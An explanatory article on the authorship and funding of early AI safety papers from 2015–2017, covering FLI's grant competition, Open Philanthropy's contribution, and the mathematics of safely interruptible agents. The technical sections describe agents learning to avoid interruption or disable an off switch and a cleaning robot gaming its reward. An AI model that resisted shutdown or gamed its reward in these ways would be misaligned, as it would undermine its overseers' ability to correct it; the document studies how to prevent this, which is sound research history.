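# Who wrote and paid for the first AI safety papers at mainstream AI conferences, 2015–2017

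## The papers, the conferences and the institutions

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of it concerns systems far more capable than any that existed in the 2010s, and for years the people worried about such systems wrote mainly for each other. In 2016 and 2017, a few papers motivated by this worry got into the main programmes of large AI conferences. Twelve people wrote the four best known while at DeepMind, OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, or the University of Oxford. Some drew a company salary, and others depended on government grants or on donors worried about the long-term future. It is fairly easy to find out who paid, but much harder to tell whether the papers would have existed without the money.

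### Main tracks, workshops and preprints

Few computer scientists paid the subject much attention until January 2015, when many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work on "robust and beneficial" AI, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a research note from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. GiveWell could not tell how many of the signatories cared about losing control of advanced systems, which was one of many items in the research agenda that came with the letter. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a typical reply to this worry, that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself, and notes that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments. To get such arguments past referees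 at conferences, researchers had to turn them into mathematics or experiments.

Conferences in computer science serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other fields. Researchers submit complete papers, referees assess them, and the conference publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings. This refereed programme is the main track. Workshops run alongside it, typically for a day, on themes chosen by a few organisers. They take shorter or less finished work, and their referees are usually less strict. A preprint is a paper that researchers post online without refereeing, often while it is still under review at a conference.

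The same paper can appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, as *The Off-Switch Game* did. The preprint was online in 2016. The workshop version (2017) was part of a meeting on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco that February. The conference version, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), is on pages 220 to 227 of the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), under the label "Main track".

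At the end of 2016, most AI safety papers at mainstream conferences were still in workshops. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, listed six papers relevant to long-term safety at that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS), which almost 6,000 people attended. Two were in the main conference and four in workshops. This is one person's list, but the proportion is probably about right. In the same period, research on how to shut down an AI system moved from workshops to a main conference. A 2015 workshop on AI and ethics included two papers on the subject, one by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and one by a group from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that also included him. A year later, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, appeared at the main Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI).

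Main-track acceptance mattered for a subject with this reputation, because it meant a paper had got past referees who need not share the researchers' worries, and a doctoral student could count it towards an academic career. Acceptance did not mean the referees agreed with those worries. NIPS publishes its referee reports, and the first report on *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a Berkeley paper about machines that must work out what a person wants, opens by describing a model for learning from demonstration. That is an ordinary topic in robotics, so a referee could like the paper without having any opinion about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

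### Reward, and four papers that use it

The four papers all draw on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is just a number that the agent receives after each step. Take a robot vacuum cleaner that earns 1 for every pile of dirt it picks up. Nobody tells it how to clean. It tries things, and comes to repeat whatever earned points. Usually the agent's target is a discounted sum,

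r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that makes early reward worth more than late reward.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a standard textbook's example of a robot that is rewarded for picking up dirt and can therefore keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. A robot that clears three piles in three steps and then stops collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that keeps picking up one pile and tipping it out earns 1 every second step, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so it earns more reward while leaving the floor dirty.

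Orseau and Armstrong set that problem aside, assume that the designer got the reward right, and worry instead about interruptions. If the owner keeps switching the cleaner off before it reaches the stairs, the machine loses reward each time and may learn to avoid the owner or disable the button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learning agent that would neither resist interruptions nor seek them out.

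Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a game in which the person knows the reward function and the robot does not. The robot is scored on the person's actual reward, so it has to find out what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four authors, gives such a robot an off switch that it can disable, and works out when the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people watch pairs of clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and choose the better one. A neural network then learned a reward function from those choices.

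| Paper | Conference | Year | Authors | Listed affiliations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI | 2016 | Laurent Orseau, Stuart Armstrong | Orseau: Google DeepMind. Armstrong: Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, and Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | NIPS | 2016 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | All: UC Berkeley. NIPS also listed OpenAI and the company Gradescope for Abbeel |
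| *The Off-Switch Game* | IJCAI | 2017 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | All: UC Berkeley. Abbeel also: OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | NIPS | 2017 | Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei | Christiano, Amodei: OpenAI. Leike, Martic, Legg: DeepMind. Brown: Google Brain |

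A footnote to Brown's entry explains that he did the work while at OpenAI, so the affiliation printed in the last column is where he went next. Armstrong had two affiliations. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduces him as a MIRI research associate, while Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, a University of Oxford announcement from the same month, gives only his Oxford post.

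The long-term motive takes up little space in any of the four papers. Three of them cite *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable machine with the wrong goal could cause human extinction. *The Off-Switch Game* instead cites a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing. The rest is mostly theorems and experiments that a reader could judge without sharing the long-term concern.

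### The institutions in 2015

DeepMind was a five-year-old London company that Google had agreed to buy in January 2014. Google would not disclose the price, but the news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), cited reports that put it between $400 million and $500 million. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, described the company's interest in reinforcement learning. The article also cited a report that Google was creating an AI ethics board as part of the deal.

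OpenAI (2015) announced on 11 December that it was a new non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and Berkeley's Pieter Abbeel among its advisers. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It also promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at Oxford. Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin, a technology writer and benefactor of the university. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, observes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011,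 while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

Stuart Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. His safety centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), did not open until August 2016, but he had been publishing since 1998 on a topic that suited safety work. This was inverse reinforcement learning, which means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student in the department. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, names his advisers as Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, so both Berkeley papers in the table are by a student and his three advisers.

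The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is also in Berkeley but is an independent non-profit. GiveWell noted that MIRI's research used more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning research did, and put its annual budget at about $1 million, roughly the same as FHI's.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind the open letter of January 2015, was founded only in 2014. It spent the rest of 2015 running a grant competition for AI safety research with $10 million from Musk, about five times the combined annual budget of MIRI and FHI.

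Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away money that comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It named risks from AI as a priority in March 2015 and later added its own money to FLI's competition. It argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that now appears under Coefficient Giving's name, that AI research was growing fast but very little of it aimed to reduce these risks, so a philanthropist could make an unusual difference.

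### Who pays for research, and what an acknowledgment proves

The simplest arrangement was for a company to pay its own researchers. DeepMind employed Orseau and Legg, and their salaries covered their work on papers. OpenAI also employed researchers, but as a non-profit it paid their salaries from donations.

University researchers usually need outside money. A government agency such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges a proposal and pays the university to carry it out. A philanthropic grant can also fund a specific project with a budget, or it can go to a whole centre with few conditions. Grants for what grantmakers call field-building are meant to create a research community and its institutions, and need not be tied to any particular paper. A named fellowship pays for one person's post and carries the donor's name. Pickles records that Armstrong was the Alexander Tamas Fellow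 in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning. These categories overlap, and Hadfield-Menell's fellowship, for example, came from the NSF.

The main documentary link between this money and a paper is the acknowledgment, a note in which authors thank people and name their funders. When authors write that a grant supported their work, it almost certainly did, but it is harder to tell from the acknowledgment how much the grant paid, when, and for what.

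Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit CHAI and Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, FLI, an NSF award and Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. They don't say how much each gave or which work it funded, so readers can't tell from the note whether one source paid for nearly all of the work or each paid for a share.

Orseau and Armstrong thank Alexander Tamas, along with "many people" at FHI, MIRI and DeepMind, and name no grant. They don't identify Tamas as a donor, which is clear only from the title of Armstrong's fellowship or from Sandberg's mention of an Alexander Tamas Initiative on AI safety at FHI. Orseau's affiliation is the only sign that DeepMind helped pay for the paper. Papers rarely list companies as funders of their own employees, so a list of acknowledged grants will tend to understate what the laboratories spent.

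The June 2016 preprint of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has no acknowledgments, while the published version credits CHAI and FLI, among others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already set out the definition of the game, the main theorems and a first version of the experiment in the preprint, two months before CHAI opened, so the centre did not pay for the original idea. FLI was already making grants in 2015, so its money could have come early enough to matter, but the acknowledgment alone is not enough to establish whether it did.

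FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg recalls that the researchers produced the "deliverables" the grant required while keeping a protected space for the questions they really cared about. He warns that his history is incomplete and biased, but a former employee has little reason to make this up. If it was at all typical, some early thinking about AI risk was done with money that funders had given for something else, and the acknowledgments in AI papers would not show it.

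## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the first formal call for research proposals on AI safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit FLI in both of their papers, so some of its grant money probably reached Berkeley's early work. Whether the money made much difference depends largely on timing, and FLI published enough dates to check this.

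### From Puerto Rico to 37 awards

FLI began 2015 with a three-day conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, attended by 79 people. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the whole conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). The open letter followed on 11 January. Its first signatories included Russell, Bostrom, Orseau and all three founders of DeepMind, including Shane Legg, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). So each of the four early papers has at least one author who publicly backed this kind of research before FLI offered any grants.

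Elon Musk had attended the conference, and CSER (2015) reported his $10 million pledge on 15 January. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reproduces a statement in which Musk explained that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. If that was his real reason, the researchers' support helped bring in the money.

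FLI opened the competition on 22 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), researchers at universities and other non-profits could apply for a share of about $6 million. Project grants would be roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for up to three years, and a centre grant could reach $1.5 million. FLI expected about half the money to go to computer science and the rest to policy, law, ethics, economics and education. Proposals had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. It also wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone, and told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF or for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

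FLI's president, Max Tegmark, reported in *AI grant results* (2015) at the end of March that about 300 teams had applied by the first deadline, 1 March, requesting a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May, a panel made the final choice in late June, and FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. About one in eight applicants received a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second round. The $100 million is a poor measure of how much good safety research needed funding. FLI had polled its reviewers on the quality of the first-round proposals, and GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong ones than the poll had implied.

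Two of the winners were then presidents of organizations that run major AI conferences. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova headed IJCAI. Dietterich received $200,000 to study how an AI system can act cautiously when it encounters something its designers did not anticipate. Rossi received $275,000 for work on safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decision-making. Their participation made it harder to dismiss AI safety as a fringe concern. It didn't necessarily help other grantees with referees, since presidents of such organizations do not normally choose the papers.

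### What FLI awarded, and to whom

The Future of Life Institute has published several different totals for the competition. It announced about $7 million in July 2015, and its annual report put the total at $7.1 million. The page now on its website, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million. The 37 individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which rounds to the announced $7 million.

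FLI recommended those 37 amounts to a fund it advised at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the researchers' institutions in yearly instalments. If a few grantees took less than the recommended sum or gave up a later instalment, the total could easily have fallen to $6.5 million, but this is a guess because FLI does not explain the lower figure. The $7.1 million figure is closer to the money available, which was $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, so it may be the total available rather than the total awarded.

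Some larger figures refer to the whole programme. The $11 million in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) headline *$11M AI safety research program launched* presumably combines Musk's full pledge with Open Philanthropy's contribution. A press summary on the Oxford Martin School's site, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, describes all $10 million as going to the 37 projects, but FLI was keeping $4 million of that for later.

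Five grants went to people or institutions close to the early papers.

| Recipient | Institution | Project | Amount recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Inferring Human Values | $227,212 |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 |
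| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford, with Cambridge | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 |

Russell received the largest of the 32 project grants. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, describes its aim as letting AI systems learn what people want by observing them, which is close to the problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The grant period began on 1 September 2015, nine months before the paper's preprint, so FLI could well have paid for some of the original work.

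Christiano proposed to study systems that act as a human overseer would have decided, without asking the overseer each time. He later became first author of the human-preferences paper, but by then he was at OpenAI, and his $50,000 grant can't have paid for much of his work in between. Fallenstein's group at MIRI planned, among other things, to improve its simple mathematical models of agents that do not resist their programmers' corrections. *Safely Interruptible Agents* is on a closely related subject, but Orseau and Armstrong name no grant.

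Bostrom's grant was more than a fifth of the total. It was for a centre run by FHI and CSER, and FLI had asked for centre proposals on AI policy and forecasting, so most of the money probably did not go towards technical research. But Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as funding both policy and technical research, and FHI was looking for machine learning researchers at the time.

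### Open Philanthropy's contribution and its review

Musk's share of the money was $6 million, on the condition that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it practically impossible to spend the whole sum if any of the chosen projects was shorter than three years. For example, if FLI committed the full $2 million in the first year and $300,000 of that went to one-year projects, only $1.7 million would fall due in each of the next two years, leaving $600,000 unspent.

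Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 eased that problem and let the panel accept more proposals. Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, helped applicants stretch short projects over a longer period so that they could draw on Musk's money. GiveWell also justified the contribution as a way to build the field. These were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and rejecting good applicants might have put them off the subject.

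Open Philanthropy also wanted a part in choosing the projects, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. Dario Amodei, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-wrote the human-preferences paper, joined the review panel. Near the end of the first round he argued for 11 proposals, and ten advanced. Of those ten, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and two either lost or withdrew.

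Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten proposals would have advanced without Amodei. Four of them were funded, which it took as a sign that his advice had been good. That success rate was slightly below the rate for the second round as a whole, roughly as you would expect if he had helped proposals near the cut-off to advance and the panel had then treated them like any others. But Amodei sat on that panel, so its decision may not have been an independent check on his judgment.

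Open Philanthropy didn't name these four projects, or most of the others, in its review because it wanted to give frank impressions without harming anyone's reputation. So outsiders can't tell whether Russell, Evans or Christiano received a grant because of Amodei's support.

In 2015 GiveWell thought it very unlikely that FLI would have funded the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's money. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cutoff for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, but FLI might have funded some of them by cutting other budgets. Six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected. Most of the competition would have gone ahead on Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy concluded that its effect on the wider results was probably fairly small.

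Much of the research might also have happened without an FLI grant. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine as promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. The review describes his confidence in both judgments as relatively low, and he was not an outside judge, because he had helped FLI run the competition before he became programme officer. Eight more grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought these recipients somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway. MIRI's grant was probably one of the eight.

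FLI reported that the grants had resulted in 43 peer-reviewed papers by April 2017, a little over one per project. It also reported that grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Both counts may include work that grantees would have done without the money. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some proposals were only nominally about safety and continued research already under way.

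Such relabelling is difficult to detect from a proposal. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for example, won $250,000 to develop methods of probabilistic reasoning with guarantees of accuracy. GiveWell thought the project promising for safety, but its topic was also an ordinary one in AI. Nothing suggests that Ermon relabelled anything, but a reviewer could not have told from the topic alone whether he had.

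The grants were also small, which limits how much of the early research they can account for. Many averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and GiveWell spoke to several applicants who were thinking of withdrawing. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to keep budgets low was part of the reason deep learning, by then one of the most active areas of AI, was under-represented among the winners. The human-preferences paper, which depends on deep learning, came from OpenAI and DeepMind, neither of which needed grants of this size.

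Some of the effect may have come through other channels. The competition supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt held at a major machine learning conference in 2016, and Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped the field. Russell pressed the NSF to include wording similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. An NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had also played a part.

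### From one grant to one paper

Evans's grant is the easiest to trace, because a main-track paper that credits it appeared within months. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, in which programs infer what people want from what they do. These programs usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, such a program will infer that they simply want to smoke.

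Evans and colleagues model two regular kinds of error. One is false belief, such as walking to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. The other is time inconsistency, which means making a plan and abandoning it when temptation comes close. They represent this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of something d days away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient the person is. Take k = 1 and a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 today, so the person takes the $100. Now move both offers 30 days into the future. The $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 they change their mind. A constant discount factor like the γ of reinforcement learning never produces this reversal, because each day of delay shrinks a reward by the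 same proportion.

The experiments use a small grid with places to eat. Alice, a simulated agent, sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. She did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but does foresee it, and takes a longer way round to the cafe. The program sees only the route. It considers many possible explanations θ, each a combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness, and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

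P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

An explanation is more likely if it was plausible to begin with and if the kind of agent it assumes would probably have taken the observed route.

In one test the agent went to the donut shop twice and to the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent really preferred the cafe, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 points. An experiment with 120 other people supports the program's account better. These participants already had evidence that the agent liked the cafe, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its choices.

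Evans and colleagues remark in the paper that before people let AI systems make choices for them, they need the systems to act reliably on their values, but the paper doesn't mention catastrophe. The grant summary, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, is more ambitious, as Evans's team also proposes to ask whether an AI could learn all of human values this way.

In the acknowledgment, all three authors credit FLI grant 2015-144846. Goodman also credits the US Office of Naval Research, and he and Stuhlmüller credit DARPA. FLI had told applicants that its projects would generally be poor candidates for DARPA funding, but DARPA was already sponsoring both men. Evans's job title, FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow, suggests that another sponsor helped pay for his post.

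The grant money arrived shortly before the paper was due. FLI paid it out on 1 September 2015, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Papers for AAAI's 2016 conference were due on 15 September, according to the timetable on the website of EAAI, a meeting held alongside it. If the grant funded all the work, the authors would have had to build the model, run experiments on 241 people and write the paper in two weeks. Evans knew from 1 July that FLI had recommended the grant, and his university might have let him spend against it early, but that would still have given them only eleven weeks.

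The research also began before the grant. Evans's 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, had modeled the same two errors using the same style of programming. He had also worked on inferring preferences with Bergen and Tenenbaum at MIT, in *Learning Structured Preferences*. The grant almost certainly did not produce the central idea, and it probably paid for little of the version that the referees first read. It could have paid for revisions before the final copy was due on 1 December, or for Evans's trip to present the paper in Phoenix in February 2016, and either would be reason enough to thank FLI.

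Evans had carried on with existing research, as Open Philanthropy feared some grantees would, but that research already dealt with a problem FLI wanted people to solve, so he had no need to relabel it. The grant is more likely to have led to his next project, an online textbook on these models, which he began in spring 2016 partly to draw people with a background in mathematics and programming into AI safety. Kumar records substantial contributions from Daniel Filan, then a research assistant, and important work on the software by John Salvatier, a professional engineer. If FLI spread the $227,212 over three years, Evans had about $76,000 a year, enough to pay for a good part of that help.

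## DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute: safely interruptible agents

Evans's colleague Stuart Armstrong had been working since at least 2010 on how people could stop or correct a machine that benefits from continuing to run. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which he wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, names no grant, so we can't compare the date of any payment with the date of the research. But both men had already published on closely related problems, so it is fairly easy to see what each brought to this one.

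### What each author brought

Armstrong's earlier idea was utility indifference. Sandberg traces it to an FHI technical report from 2010, and Armstrong took it to the 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. Suppose a robot expects 10 points if it keeps working and only 2 if someone stops it. It can gain 8 points by staying out of reach. Under a scheme like Armstrong's, the robot receives those 8 points when someone stops it, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to resist. Orseau and Armstrong describe this as a first attempt that removes the bias from a single interruption, but people may need to stop a robot hundreds of times while it is still learning.

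Orseau studied universal agents, idealised learners that could in principle cope with any environment a computer can simulate. The best known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every such environment, updates its beliefs on new evidence, and plans accordingly. No computer could run AIXI, so researchers use it to prove what is possible in principle. In 2013 Orseau proved that AIXI can fail to reach optimal behaviour however long it learns. In 2011 he and Mark Ring had written about agents that find shortcuts to reward, defeating the reward function's purpose.

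The joint paper therefore seems to take its problem from Armstrong and its mathematical framework from Orseau, though the division was probably less clear-cut. In a press release from the Future of Humanity Institute (2016), Orseau called Armstrong's technical skills, creativity and critical thinking essential to the work.

The two institutions had been in contact for years. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, when his company was new, and FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* to attendees. Neither Sandberg nor the press release records who suggested a joint paper. In June 2016, Orseau described the paper as one of the first steps toward AI safety research, so joint technical work was probably still new.

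### How interruptions bias a learner

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent going out, a trip is worth only 0.5 on average. By shutting the robot down to keep it dry, its owner accidentally teaches it to stay indoors.

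Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data to fix this can create a new bias. If an operator stops a robot whenever it is about to fall off a cliff and then deletes those trips, the robot learns about cliffs only from the times when nothing went wrong.

A smaller example with two states makes the problem exact. In state 1 the agent can choose action b, which earns 0.9 and leaves it where it is, or action a, which earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a earns 1 again. The discount factor is 0.5, so always choosing a is worth

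1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

and always choosing b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If nobody interferes, a is better.

Now suppose that an operator presses a button whenever the agent is in state 2, and that with probability θ the button forces it to take action b, which earns nothing there. The agent still gets 1 for its first step, but its average reward for the second step falls to 1 − θ. Even if nobody ever interrupted it again after that, always choosing a would be worth only

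1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − θ/2

With θ = 0.5 this is 1.75, less than the 1.8 from always choosing b. The true value is even lower, because later interruptions also reduce the reward. So b is the better choice whenever θ is above 0.4, and possibly for some lower values.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore choose b forever. It never enters state 2, so the operator never gets another chance to interrupt it. The agent avoids interruptions only because they reduce its reward. Nobody programmed it to preserve itself, and it has no concept of a button.

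### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as something that happens in its environment. The agent has its own policy π, a rule for choosing actions. The designers add a second policy, πᴵᴺᵀ, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, and a function I between 0 and 1 that specifies when to interrupt. The agent then acts according to the mixture

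θI × πᴵᴺᵀ + (1 − θI) × π

so it follows the interruption policy with probability θI and its own policy the rest of the time. Here θ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, and not the chance that someone presses it.

They call an agent safely interruptible if, whatever interruptions the designers choose, θ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns the right behaviour. More exactly, in the situations the agent reaches while people keep interrupting it, the gap between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's learned policy must shrink to zero over time. Both values assume that nobody will interrupt again. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.) The agent that always chooses b fails this test because its policy is worth 1.8 when 2 is available, so the gap stays at 0.2.

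Q-learning, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning, passes the test. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions it could take there. In the example, after taking a in state 1, the agent looks up the best action in state 2. That is a, even if the operator then forces it to take b. The estimates for state 1 settle at 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so the agent goes on choosing a.

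Sarsa, another standard algorithm, moves its estimate towards

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent really takes next. If the operator forces b, the low value of b in state 2 enters the calculation and drags down the estimate for a in state 1. With θ at 0.5 or more, Sarsa ends up preferring b. The repair is small: the modified algorithm picks a′ from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has made it do something else. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible.

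Both proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. If it always obeyed the button, it could never find out what would have happened otherwise, so θ has to start below 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent obeys 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. With c = 0.01, it obeys 99.9% of the time after 100 visits, but it gets very few chances to learn what would happen without an interruption.

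Commenting on Orseau and Armstrong's paper, a LessWrong reader objected that nobody can trust an off switch as a failsafe if the agent must sometimes ignore it. In the same discussion, one author told another reader that they were working on the problem of θ, since the agent has to explore but people also need to be able to interrupt it in practice. The objection seems right for an emergency stop, where a single failure could be a disaster. It matters much less for a robot in training, which someone can interrupt again.

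### The ideal agent and its limits

Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample. They start with an agent designed by Hutter and Tor Lattimore, which has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. It acts as if the first environment on the list that fits its experience were real, and it occasionally experiments at random. These experiments can expose a false belief, but an interruption can cut them short.

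With the original schedule of experiments, θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), which is about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made the experiments more frequent so θ could rise as 1 − 1/log t, which is about 0.93 by then. The agent would still ignore roughly one interruption in fourteen at that point. They prove the modified agent meets the weaker version of their definition.

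So an extremely capable agent does not have to resist interruption. But this agent is safe because of how it learns, and the proof does not cover systems that learn in other ways. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all algorithms can be made safely interruptible so easily, for example those that use policy search, where a program adjusts its behaviour directly. Their definition also concerns only what an agent learns in the long run, and sets no limit on how badly it may behave before then.

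MIRI presented the result as one part of corrigibility, its term for an agent's willingness to let its operators correct or replace it. MIRI said that utility indifference addresses changes to the agent's goals, while safe interruptibility addresses changes to its everyday behaviour. Another LessWrong reader thought that even this claimed too much, and that the method only prevents a kind of distraction during training. That is close to what the theorems establish. The Q-learning proof does not cover what a system would do if it worked out from other evidence that it probably had an off switch.

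In April 2017, other researchers released a preprint, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that extended the definition from a single learner to several learning at once.

### Meetings, seminars and a shared recruit

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016, its researchers and DeepMind's met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety, alternating between Oxford and London. At the last seminar before the review, Orseau gave an overview of his work on models of agents, and Evans led a discussion of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which the Berkeley group had released as a preprint months earlier. The review doesn't give a starting date for the meetings, so they may have led to the interruptibility paper or grown out of it.

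FHI also hired Jan Leike in the second quarter of 2016, according to a summer update from the institute. He soon moved to DeepMind but remained an FHI research associate. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired him, Pedro Ortega and FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna for its AI safety group, and that it was unclear when DeepMind had set up the group.

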